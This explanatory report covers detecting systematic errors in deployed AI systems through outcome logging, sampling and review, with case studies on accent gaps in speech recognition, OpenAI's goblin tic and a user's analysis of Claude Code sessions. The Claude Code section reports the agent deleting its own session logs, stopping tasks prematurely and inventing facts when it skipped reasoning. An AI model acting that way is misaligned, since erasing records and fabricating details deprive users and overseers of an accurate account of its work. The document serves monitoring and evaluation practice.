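# Detecting systematic errors in deployed AI systems through outcome logging and review

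## What systematic errors, logs and review are

Outcome logging and review is a way to find faults in an AI system that people already use. The developer records what the system received, what it did and, where possible, what happened afterwards. People or software then check the records for mistakes. Developers use the method on credit models, speech recognisers and chatbots, and increasingly on agents, which are AI systems that use tools and take a series of actions with little supervision. The method mainly targets systematic errors, which recur under the same conditions, because they can repeatedly harm one group of users while the system's average performance looks good.

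### Systematic and random error

Suppose two speech-to-text systems are each 95% accurate. The first makes errors at random, so any user may encounter one, but someone who tries twice has only about a 1 in 400 chance of failing both times. The second makes all its errors on speakers of one dialect, who are 5% of its users, and it fails them every time, however often they try.

The first system's errors are random, and the second's are systematic. A systematic error recurs under identifiable conditions, so its cases share a cause. The idea comes from the science of measurement. JCGM, the international committee that maintains the field's standard vocabulary, defines systematic error as the component of measurement error that "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner" across repeated measurements. Random error is the remainder. The National Cancer Institute's *Types of Measurement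 Error*, which concerns dietary surveys, states that repeating measurements does not reduce systematic error. Likewise, a developer cannot average the fault away by waiting for more traffic.

Machine learning has its own version of the definition. Researchers call a subset of cases that share a feature, such as a language, a setting or a week, a slice. In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) a slice counts as an error slice when its average loss (a numerical penalty for wrong answers) exceeds the average over all cases by more than a chosen margin ε:

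average loss in the slice > average loss over all cases + ε

With a penalty of 1 for each failure, the dialect slice scores 1.00, compared with 0.05 overall. A high score alone doesn't show that an error is systematic, because the first system's scattered failures would also score 1.00 if they were grouped together. But a set of random misclassifications is unlikely to be coherent, as *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) points out, and nothing its members have in common would predict the next failure. *Domino* (2022) therefore looks for slices that match a concept a domain expert would recognise. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) sets a stricter requirement, that the errors in a slice have the same root cause. This is useful to a developer because one correction can then remove all the errors in the slice.

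A systematic error's effect on the average depends on its prevalence, the share of cases in which the fault occurs. The dialect fault has a prevalence of 5% across all traffic and 100% within the slice. If dialect speakers were one user in a thousand, the same total failure would lower overall accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point, and few people watching a dashboard would notice.

Real speech recognisers show the same pattern less starkly. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, ran 16 systems from 2021 to 2025 on eight sets of recordings covering many English accents. In each set they compared a standard accent, mainstream US or southern British, with the accent that the systems handled worst. The average gap in word error rate, roughly the share of words a system gets wrong, ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 for Vietnamese-accented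 English. These gaps are larger than a typical minority accent would show, because the comparison used the worst accent in each set. Still, a low overall error rate was little assurance that a system would handle every accent well. NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen topped a public leaderboard with an error rate of 5%, but its error rates on Cantonese-accented and Nkore-accented English were 6.7 and 10.1 percentage points higher than those of older versions of OpenAI's Whisper.

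Written language shows a similar effect. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) took questions that language models had answered correctly in standard American English and asked them again in other dialects. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, accuracy fell by 7 to 20 points for African American and Singaporean English.

### What a log holds

A log is the stored record of a system's inputs, outputs, actions and circumstances. For a chatbot, this is mostly the user's messages, the developer's standing instructions and the replies. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the UK AI Security Institute and partner organisations, also lists metadata such as timestamps, error codes and the number of tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes).

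An agent leaves a much longer record, which includes its messages, its tool calls and their results, the commands it typed and the files it changed. A run may take a handful of calls or thousands of steps, according to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026). Where a program grades the work, the log should also include the grader's input, rubric and decision, because without them a reviewer cannot tell whether the work was bad or the grade was wrong.

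A long log can still lack the information a reviewer needs. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and found that logging tools commonly keep inputs, results, timing and context, but fewer keep the agent's stated reasoning or the permissions under which it acted. Logs can also lack links between components. For example, two agents may each have a full record of their own work, with no record that one handed the task to the other. Failures in the interaction between people and the system are even harder to see in these logs. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* gives unclear roles and poor delegation as examples, and argues that the usual system-level events do not capture them.

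The log of a risk-scoring model, such as one a bank uses to estimate whether a borrower will repay, is short by comparison. Each row holds the applicant's details, the score, the model version, the date and the bank's decision.

The score in that row is an output, meaning something the system produced. An outcome is what happened in the world afterward, in this case whether the borrower repaid. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other US bank regulators, calls the comparison of outputs with outcomes "outcomes analysis" and treats persistent deviations as a possible reason to adjust or rebuild the model. The guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI, for which the comparison is usually harder. For a coding agent, the outcome is whether the program it wrote works once people depend on it. For a chatbot, it is what happened to the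 person who followed its answer, which the developer seldom learns. Developers often use a proxy outcome instead, a recorded stand-in such as a thumbs-up. The bank's outcome records are also incomplete, because it never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

### From a fault to knowledge of the fault

Between a fault in the system and a developer who knows about it lie five steps. The dialect example shows what each involves.

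1. The fault leaves a trace in the record. If the developer stores the transcript and discards the audio, a misheard sentence may read like any other sentence, and no amount of care will reveal the mistake.
2. Someone selects the case for review. Production traffic, meaning the requests that real users send and the system's responses, usually far exceeds review capacity, the number of cases that reviewers can examine properly in a given time.
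3. The reviewer recognises the fault. Sensitivity is the share of faulty cases that a reviewer recognises as faulty, and specificity is the share of sound cases that the reviewer correctly passes. A reviewer who does not know the dialect may blame the microphone.
4. Separate findings come together as a pattern. One reviewer has written "poor audio" and another "user unclear", and somebody has to lay the cases side by side and notice that the speakers have a dialect in common.
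5. Someone traces the cause. The dialect may be missing from the training data, or a filter may be cutting off sounds that it treats as noise, and the two call for different corrections.

Losses at the first three steps multiply. Suppose that a fault produces 10,000 faulty cases, that 80% of them leave a trace, that reviewers examine 1% of those, and that they recognise half of what they examine:

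10,000 × 0.80 × 0.01 × 0.50 = 40

The other 9,960 cases pass without notice. Forty cases would be plenty for one attentive person to suspect a pattern, but if 20 reviewers share the work, they find two each on average. Chance spreads the cases unevenly, so about three reviewers would find none and about three would find four or more. Hardly any reviewer sees enough cases to suspect a pattern, so unless they pool their findings, the organisation doesn't learn of the fault despite having 40 pieces of evidence.

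False alarms make pooling harder. Suppose the 10,000 faulty cases arose among a million requests, a prevalence of 1%, and the reviewers sampled 1% of all requests. They would then also read 9,900 sound cases and, with a specificity of 95%, wrongly mark 495 of them. Each reviewer would have about 27 marked cases, two of them caused by the fault, and the pooled total would be 535. Reviewers could find a pattern in the pooled cases only if the records also included the speaker, the language and the system version.

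These figures are invented, but the same multiplication works for any figures and can show where improvement would matter most. Perfect logging would raise the 40 findings to 50, while either doubling the number of reviewed cases or recognising every fault in them would raise the findings to 80. If only 8% of the cases had left a trace, the reviewers would have found four, and logging would be the first thing to fix. The rates also depend on one another, because a fuller record takes longer to read and reviewers with more to look at may miss more faults.

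### Why testing before release does not settle the matter

Developers test their systems before release, and a good test that included dialect speakers would have caught the dialect fault. Metzger and colleagues counted 61 evaluations on English test sets in the technical reports for the systems they studied, and 12 of these took some account of accents. The reports on three of the systems included no such evaluations.

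A test set can miss rare faults even when it has the right mixture of cases. A fault that affects one case in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of never appearing in a test of 1,000 cases, but a service with a million requests a day would produce about a hundred examples of it daily. Systems also change after the test. Metzger and colleagues found that, on one set of recordings, Meta's MMS model had a word error rate for Nkore-accented English 65 points higher than that of an earlier Whisper model. A company that switched from that Whisper model to MMS would have introduced a new systematic error, while error rates for mainstream speakers would have changed considerably less.

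*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest account of what happens after AI systems are released. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. It argues against relying on tests alone because most tests take place in controlled settings, a system may respond differently to the same input on different occasions, and no laboratory reproduces the variety of real use.

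NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 federal specialists, one with 26 from outside government and a large one with 157 participants, and reviewed 87 papers. The staff sorted what they heard and read into six categories of monitoring:

- functionality, or whether the system continues to work as intended;
- operations, or whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure;
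- human factors, which covers how people and the system interact and whether its outputs are clear and of high quality;
- security against attack and misuse;
- compliance with laws, standards and guidelines;
- large-scale impacts on human flourishing.

The dialect fault belongs under functionality. A fault that arises only from how people use the system would come under human factors, which took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature.

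Overall, Rao and colleagues find that best practices, validated methods and even a common terminology are "nascent". Workshop participants said it was often unclear what to monitor and how to respond to an anomaly. Several of the barriers that Rao and colleagues list affect particular steps between a fault occurring and people learning about it. Logs are scattered across distributed infrastructure, so the trace is incomplete. Human reviewers struggle to keep up as a system gains users. The correct answers needed to check the output arrive late, are expensive or never come, so reviewers lack a standard for recognising faults. Organisations have little incentive to share incidents, which makes it harder to pool them across companies.

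This evidence is a survey of informed opinion. The workshop hosts took notes but made no recordings, the literature search stopped in June 2025, and nobody measured how many faults any monitoring scheme catches or misses. The evidence does establish that practitioners across government, industry and universities lacked an agreed method. Research has grown quickly since then, but Wang and colleagues, who surveyed 90 studies dating up to August 2026, also conclude that detailed logs do not necessarily provide enough evidence.

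### Four views on where to look

People disagree about which step most needs strengthening. Some would record everything, because nobody can review a case that wasn't recorded. The EU AI Act partly adopts this view in *Article 12*, which requires that high-risk systems be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, starting in December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the type of system. Others would have experts read a small sample carefully, because skilled attention is scarcer than data and an expert can learn more from a few hundred cases than anyone learns from a large archive that nobody reads. A third group would use scanners to read every log, because reading every transcript by hand is impractical in a large dataset, as Dubois and colleagues observe. Scanners are programs, often language models with written instructions, that search logs for a pattern. A fourth group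 thinks developers should look beyond their own logs to complaints, incident reports and outside audits, because the people affected by an outcome may know about a fault long before it appears in the developer's records.

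## The case for recording everything

The argument for recording everything is that developers can delete a detail they don't need, having wasted only some disk space, but they cannot recover one they discarded, because the request is over and the conditions behind it may have changed. Developers also have to choose what to log before they know which faults their system has, so they are least able to judge which details will matter when they make that choice.

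Choosing which details to log becomes harder when a fault depends on a combination of them. Suppose that 40 details of a request could matter, such as the language, the device and the model version, and that a developer logs 20 of them. If every detail is equally likely to matter, the log will be adequate for half of the faults that depend on one detail, about 24% of those that depend on two (20/40 × 19/39), and about 12% of those that depend on three. These figures are too low, because developers guess better than chance. But the faults they can guess in advance are also the ones that tests before release are most likely to catch.

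### What a full record allows

A full record lets a developer compare error rates across groups of requests, which requires data on successes as well as failures. If a speech-recognition company kept only complaints and found that 60% came from people using phones, it couldn't tell whether its system failed more often on phones without knowing what share of all requests came from them. If it recorded every request, it could calculate an error rate for each device, language setting and software version.

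The company can also tell when the system's performance changed. If transcripts of one dialect got worse on the day a new noise filter went live, the filter is a likely cause. The company can see this only if it has records from the weeks before the change, when nobody had a particular reason to keep them.

To reproduce a case, an engineer needs a record of the exact input, the developer's standing instructions, the model version, the settings and whatever the system's tools returned. Even then, the engineer may have to run the case many times, because the same input can produce different outputs. These records also let developers replay old conversations through a new model before they release it.

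Finally, a developer who suspects a pattern can search stored responses for it. Without them, the developer can start counting only after suspecting the pattern, and has no earlier figure to compare with the result.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

A verbal habit in ChatGPT shows how much can depend on such a search. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that, starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models began putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. A model fault often appears as a falling test score or a jump in a training metric that engineers can trace to a particular change. This habit developed gradually without either sign, and a single "little goblin" in an answer looked harmless.

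The investigation began after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, when users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar and OpenAI started checking its responses for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few responses asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find the numbers especially alarming at the time.

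With GPT-5.4, a few months later, both users and staff noticed a larger increase. A second analysis found the creatures concentrated in production traffic from people who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. This setting added instructions to be playful and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses and 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives the difference in frequency:

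(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 26.7 ÷ 0.34 ≈ 78

A Nerdy response therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as a response under any other setting. Because so few responses were Nerdy, the average over all traffic was only about 2.9 times the rate under the other settings. Someone watching that average would have seen a modest rise but not its source. OpenAI could find the source because it could link each response to its personality setting. If the log had held only the text, the same count would have given only an overall total.

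The Nerdy instructions explained some of the playfulness, but mentions of goblins and gremlins had been rising from one model to the next, and OpenAI suspected that training was a cause. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a reward signal scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that did not. Comparing outputs within a task controlled for subject matter, since a question about a fantasy game would lead to mentions of goblins under any reward. The signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the creature outputs in 76.2% of the datasets. If the scores had been unrelated to the creature words, those outputs would have scored higher in roughly half.

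That did not explain the goblins in ordinary responses, where the Nerdy reward did not apply. OpenAI tracked mentions during training with and without the Nerdy instructions and found that both rose by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI's explanation is that the reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned creatures, and that reusing model-written answers as examples in later training then made the model more likely to mention creatures with or without the instructions. A search of the training examples for GPT-5.5 found many goblins and gremlins, and further checks added raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons to the list of tics. Most of the mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate, so somebody had to read the results of even a simple word count.

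OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training. Employees who tested it in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, and the company added an instruction to suppress them.

The case is strong evidence that stored records can help trace a suspected fault to its cause, but weaker evidence that they help anyone suspect the fault in the first place. OpenAI had the responses all along, but it looked for the words only because a researcher had noticed them, and it found the link to Nerdy only after GPT-5.4, when the next model was already in training. The fault was also unusually easy to count because it consisted of particular words, whereas a fault such as bad legal advice has no such marker.

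### What one user's logs showed about Claude Code

Users can do the same kind of work if they hold the logs themselves. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves a file for each session on the user's own computer. In early 2026, many of its heaviest users came to believe it had got worse. Fortune (2026) reported that users had cancelled subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chip maker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* linked a long complaint on Claude Code's GitHub page to that executive, Stella Laurenzo.

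Laurenzo's complaint stood out for the data behind it, which came from the logs of the developer benvanik. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) contains the full analysis, which Claude wrote. It covers 6,852 session files from four software projects between 30 January and 1 April 2026, with 234,760 tool calls and more than 18,000 user prompts.

The main measure was how many files the agent read for each one it edited. A careful programmer reads the surrounding code before making a change, as the agent did early in the period. The analysis also counted edits to files the agent had not recently read, visible self-corrections such as "oh wait", and the times the user interrupted the agent.

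| Measure | 30 Jan–12 Feb | 13 Feb–7 Mar | 8–23 Mar |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

All four measures worsened in both steps. They come from different parts of the record. Interruptions reflect the user's reactions to the work, while the other three measures describe the agent's conduct. Together they make it hard to dismiss the complaint as a change of mood.

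The analysis concluded that the agent had become careless because it was reasoning less. A language model such as Claude can write out its reasoning before it acts, and in early March Anthropic began to hide that text from users. Each passage of reasoning still carried a signature, a string of characters whose length correlated strongly with that of the passage (0.971 across 7,146 passages where both were visible). From the signatures, the analysis estimated that the median passage had shrunk from about 2,200 characters to about 600. It also concluded that the drop in quality "precisely" matched the hiding of the reasoning.

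The analysis's own figures don't support that match. Reads per edit fell from 6.3 in the week of 2 February to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, but Anthropic did not start hiding the reasoning until 5 March. Shorter reasoning is a better explanation, since its estimated length had already dropped by two-thirds in late February. It fits the later decline less well, because the estimated length after 12 March was no lower than in the first days of the month, yet the user was interrupting the agent about three times as often as before.

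The user's work had also changed. In February the user ran one to three sessions at a time. In early March this rose to between five and ten or more, across ten projects, and some agents were starting other agents. Monthly requests to the model went up 80-fold, while the user's prompts hardly increased. The write-up attributes part of the rise to this expansion and the rest to wasted effort, but the split is a guess. New projects and unattended agents could lower the number of reads per edit even if the model had stayed the same.

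The baseline also rests on little data. Calculating from the published percentages gives about 1,160 edits in the good period and about 14,900 in the bad one. Reads per edit were 21.8 in the first, partial week and fell in each of the next three, so there is no stable period to use as a baseline. The January sessions might have provided one, but according to the developer, Claude had deleted those logs. An agent's ability to delete its own logs is a good reason to keep a copy where it can't delete them.

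One of the most striking figures in the analysis is the count of 173 violations after 8 March and none before. The count comes from a small program, written by the developer in response to such incidents, that blocked the agent from stopping when a reply contained phrases such as "good stopping point". The program could not have caught any violations before it existed, but anyone with full logs of the earlier sessions can search them for the same phrases.

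Anthropic told Axios (*Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*, 2026) that it had changed the default level of reasoning in Claude Code, but denied the motive many users suspected, a shortage of computing power. It later traced the trouble to three changes. The first dated from early March, as an engineering executive pointed out to LeadDev, so these changes cannot explain the mid-February fall in reads per edit. That part of the decline may have had another cause or may reflect changes in the developer's work.

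Anthropic's records helped narrow the search. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code (bcherny online), read five transcripts after a user supplied their identifiers. The stored settings showed that every request had asked for high reasoning effort, which ruled out the lowered default as the explanation for those sessions. The model had produced no reasoning in the turns where it invented facts, including a version number and a list of software packages, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Five transcripts cannot show how often the model skips reasoning and still answers correctly, but they gave Anthropic's engineers something specific to test.

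### What European law requires

The EU AI Act makes some recording a legal requirement. Article 12 requires automatic logging, but only for high-risk systems. These include systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and safety components of certain regulated products covered by Annex I. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its release, and overseeing its daily operation.

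The EU AI Act requires much less than recording everything. As appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* observes, the Act does not specify which concrete data to record. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, where the log must contain at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. A log that met only this minimum would help with false matches, but it would be useless for finding a group of people whom the system regularly fails to match, because it need not include their images. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls do not satisfy Article 12 where people and an AI system share the work.

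Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Deployers, the organisations that use the system, have a similar six-month duty under Article 26. Six months is long enough to compare a new model with the previous one, but the outcomes of many loans would still be years away.

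These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

The postponement did not cover Article 72, which requires post-market monitoring, the collection and analysis of data on how a system performs after release. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* records that this duty began to apply on 2 August 2026 for high-risk systems under Section A of Annex I. Formally, some providers must therefore monitor systems that do not yet have to keep logs. The practical effect is probably small, because the amended transitional rules exempt a system that reaches the market before the high-risk requirements begin, until its design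 changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template that providers may use.

The amendment also lets the EU's AI Office order some companies to retain data that it needs to check their compliance. This power applies mainly to systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and to very large online platforms. Such an order can preserve only data that the company has recorded.

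### Privacy

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and a complete log keeps all of it in one place, where an intruder or a curious employee might read it. The case for recording everything also conflicts directly, in principle, with European data-protection law, under which an organisation should collect personal data for a specified purpose and keep no more than that purpose requires. The case for recording everything depends on not knowing in advance what the data will be for.

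The European Union's amended AI Act leaves the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, intact apart from specific exceptions, and data-protection law overrides the Act's six-month retention period where the two conflict. A company therefore cannot rely on Article 12 to justify keeping every conversation indefinitely.

The conflict is sharpest when a developer wants to find out whether a system fails people of one ethnic origin or with one medical condition. The developer has to know who belongs to the group, and the law protects that information most strictly. A new Article 4a allows providers and deployers to use it for detecting and correcting bias, but only where strictly necessary and where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access, keep the data from other parties and document why they needed it. They must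 also delete it once they have corrected the bias, or earlier if its retention period ends. This protection is reasonable, but if the same fault returns in a later model, the developer will have to collect the data again to detect it.

Defenders of full logging reply that a developer can keep different parts of a record for different lengths of time. Model versions, settings and error codes reveal much less about a person than the text of a conversation, so a company might keep them for years and delete the text after a few weeks. The goblin case suggests that this would often work. The first count needed text from shortly before and after a launch, and the decisive second count needed text linked to a setting. Slow changes are harder to detect this way, because once the text is gone, a company has only the counts that somebody thought to make while it existed. The company therefore still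 has to guess in advance what will matter.

Another reply to the privacy objection is to leave the records with the user. Claude Code's session files were on the developer's own machine, and the developer chose what to publish. The user who sent Cherny session identifiers made a similar choice. This consent answers much of the objection, but the people who volunteer their transcripts are mostly those who have already noticed a problem, since users who haven't noticed one have no reason to send anything.

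### Cost and storage

Text is cheap to store. According to the benvanik analysis, one very heavy user sent the model about 20.5 billion tokens in March 2026, which is about 82 gigabytes at roughly four characters per token. Ordinary cloud storage costs two or three cents per gigabyte a month, so keeping every request in full for six months would cost around $12. Running the model on the same requests would have cost an estimated $42,121 at list prices. Most of the 82 gigabytes is repetition, because an agent resends its earlier context with each request, so a log that stored each passage once would be far smaller.

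Audio and video take up much more room, and storage is only part of the expense. Engineers also have to spend time joining the scattered logs that Rao and colleagues describe before anyone can use them, because one request may pass through a safety filter, a model, a search tool and a billing service, each with its own records. The company must also secure the archive and answer legal requests for its contents. These costs continue as long as the data exists, whether or not anyone looks at it.

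An operator can save on storage by keeping the circumstances of every request but the full text of only a random sample. This can be enough for counting errors. Suppose that ordinary responses mentioned goblins once in 10,000 and Nerdy responses 78 times in 10,000. Out of ten million responses, a 1% sample would contain about 20 mentions among 2,500 Nerdy responses and about 10 among 97,500 others, which would clearly show that the mentions were concentrated in Nerdy responses. A sample of 10,000 responses would contain only about three mentions, too few to show a pattern. Sampling is much less useful for investigating individual complaints. If a user reports that the system invented a fact last Thursday, there is a 99% chance that the text of that conversation was not saved.

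## The case for reading a small sample with care

Supporters of careful reading think a developer learns more from a few hundred randomly chosen cases, read in full by someone who knows the domain, than from millions of records that nobody opens. The goblin investigation supports them on one point, because the search for creature words began after a researcher noticed them in a few responses. Developers can count a fault only after someone has thought to look for it, and people often get that idea from reading cases.

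Reading a small sample with care also eases the problem of pooling findings from many reviewers, because one person can read the whole sample. If a fault affects 5% of requests, someone who reads 300 random cases will see about 15 examples within a few days and have a fair chance of noticing what they share.

### How to read a sample

Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach a course on evaluating AI products, call the practice error analysis. *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) describes a six-step version that comes from qualitative research, where social scientists use it on interviews.

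1. Draw a sample of complete user sessions.
2. Read them without a fixed list of categories.
3. Write a free-text note on whatever seems wrong. In a long session the first failure matters most, because an early mistake often causes the later ones.
4. Group similar notes into fault types.
5. Count the cases of each type.
6. Read more cases, and stop when new ones no longer reveal a fault type or change an existing one.

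Suppose the notes on a shop's chatbot include "quoted last year's price", "gave the old returns period" and "wrong Sunday hours". A reader who started with the categories "pricing", "returns" and "opening times" would file them separately. Someone who grouped the notes afterwards might see that all three answers came from outdated documents and that one correction would fix them.

Husain and Shankar want a domain expert to do the reading, ideally one person with the final say. Their later *How many examples do I need for an eval?* (2026) recommends reviewing at least 100 sessions, the first 30 before an AI agent suggests any faults, because early suggestions can bias the reader. After that, software can take over some of the repetitive work. Husain's *Automating Error Analysis* (2026) describes a tool that rechecks earlier records each time the reader names a new pattern.

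These numbers are rules of thumb from practice. The work is slow even with help. *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*, a post on Simon Willison's blog, quotes Husain saying this kind of work took 60–80% of development time on their projects.

The sample that Husain and Shankar recommend is also deliberately varied. An agent sorts the sessions into clusters and picks from different ones, so the reader sees many kinds of fault, but the counts are unreliable estimates of how common each fault is. A fault that occurs only in one unusual cluster will look more common than it is. A developer who wants to know how often a fault occurs needs a random sample, or a way to correct for how the cases were chosen. Dubois and colleagues similarly distinguish exploring transcripts, which can include reading only the start and end of some, from the systematic analysis that has to follow.

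The stopping rule is also weaker than it seems. Even if reviewers find nothing new in 30 random cases in a row, undiscovered faults could still affect nearly 10% of requests.

### Criteria that change during the reading

The advice to start without categories draws on *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), a study in which nine practitioners tried a tool called EvalGen. They marked a language model's answers as good or bad after it had extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from tweets. While they graded, EvalGen wrote automatic checks and kept those that best matched their grades.

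Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they graded. They added criteria when they met a new kind of bad answer, and they reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two participants began by failing any answer that included something other than a proper noun, then decided that an answer was acceptable if most of its entities were proper nouns. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an answer that did not seem bad, just to stay consistent with earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues used the term "criteria drift" for this process, in which people work out the criteria they need for grading by grading answers.

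Shankar and colleagues doubt that people's criteria would settle if they graded for longer, because participants were adapting their criteria to the answers they saw, and a new model would produce different answers. Their study can't resolve the question, because some participants stopped after ten grades, none graded for more than about ten minutes at a stretch, and the researchers had chosen the task.

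Later work suggests that the problem isn't limited to short sessions, though not all of it supports using small samples. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026), researchers analysed a language model's errors after it had labelled a large collection of texts, then tightened the rules for the human coders and corrected some of the answers that had been treated as right. They also observed that such ambiguities are hard to detect in a small test sample. *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant* (2025) found that disagreements between an AI assistant and human coders rose modestly over the last fifth of the documents, possibly because the coders had tired or begun to read the categories differently.

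Shifting criteria can produce a false trend. If a reviewer fails 10% of the first 150 cases, relaxes a rule and then fails 6% of the next 150, the system appears to have improved. The reviewer has to regrade the first batch under the final rule before counting failures. In a monthly audit, the standard may change without anyone deciding to change it. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) addresses the same problem in AI judges by having the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labelled items. Because the items stay the same, any change in their scores must come from the judge. A manager could check human reviewers in the same way by including a few old cases in each month's sample, provided the reviewers don't recognise them.

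### How much a clean sample proves

Surgeons faced this statistical problem long before AI developers did. Some were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them that a risk can be real even if the harm has not happened yet.

If a fault has prevalence p, the chance that n random cases all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the prevalence at which that chance falls to 5%:

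(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 300 cases without a fault, a developer can be 95% confident that the prevalence is below 1%, because the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of cases. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The approximation works well for more than about 30 cases.

The same rule applies to a subgroup, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for age and sex groups in drug trials. In that case, n is the number of cases from the subgroup. If dialect speakers are 5% of users, a random sample of 300 cases includes about 15 from dialect speakers. Even if all 15 are successes, the failure rate for dialect speakers could still be as high as 18%.

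The calculation also assumes that the reader recognises every fault. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked whenever they report "zero events". According to *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps*, annotators who are tired after hundreds of samples can miss up to half of the defects. If the reader catches a fraction s of the faults, the bound becomes 3/(s × n), so when s is 50%, the 300 clean cases show only that the prevalence is probably below 2%.

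A developer can rearrange the formula to plan an audit. If a fault occurs in a share p of cases, a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) random cases. If the reader notices the fault in only a share s of the cases that contain it, the number rises to ln(0.05)/ln(1 − s × p).

| Prevalence of the fault | Cases needed if the reader recognises every fault | Cases needed if the reader recognises half |
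|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 0.8% | 373 | 748 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 59,914 |

Given these figures, a few hundred cases is a sensible sample size for finding common faults. The figures are minimums, because one example is rarely enough to recognize a pattern. The reader needs about 785 cases for a 95% chance of seeing three examples of the 0.8% fault.

False alarms complicate the count. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints*, which concerns a tapeworm disease, gives a formula for the number of positive tests to expect. In terms of reviewing, it is:

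expected marks = n × [(1 − specificity) × (1 − p) + sensitivity × p]

A reader with 95% specificity and 50% sensitivity who reviews 400 cases would mark about 20 if there were no fault and about 21 if a fault affected 0.8% of them. These totals are too close to tell the two situations apart. But an expert can reread 21 marked cases in an afternoon and discard those marked by mistake, which is hardly possible with the marks from a million records.

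When the sample does contain faults, the usual margin of error can mislead. Three faults in 100 cases give a textbook 95% interval from −0.3% to 6.3%, even though prevalence cannot be negative. In simulations, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that such intervals tend to miss the true value more often than they should when samples are small. Wilson intervals, which use a different formula, and Bayesian intervals remained reliable. For three faults in 100 cases, the Wilson interval runs from 1.0% to 8.5%.

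### Why changes are harder to detect

Suppose a system normally fails on 5% of requests, and an update introduces a new fault that affects another 0.8%. To tell a failure rate of 5.8% from one of 5%, with an 80% chance of detecting the rise and a 5% two-sided test, a developer needs about 12,500 cases from before the update and 12,500 from after it:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.058 × 0.942) / 0.008² ≈ 12,500

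The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting a rise half as large takes about four times as many cases. At three minutes a case, reading the two samples would take 1,250 hours.

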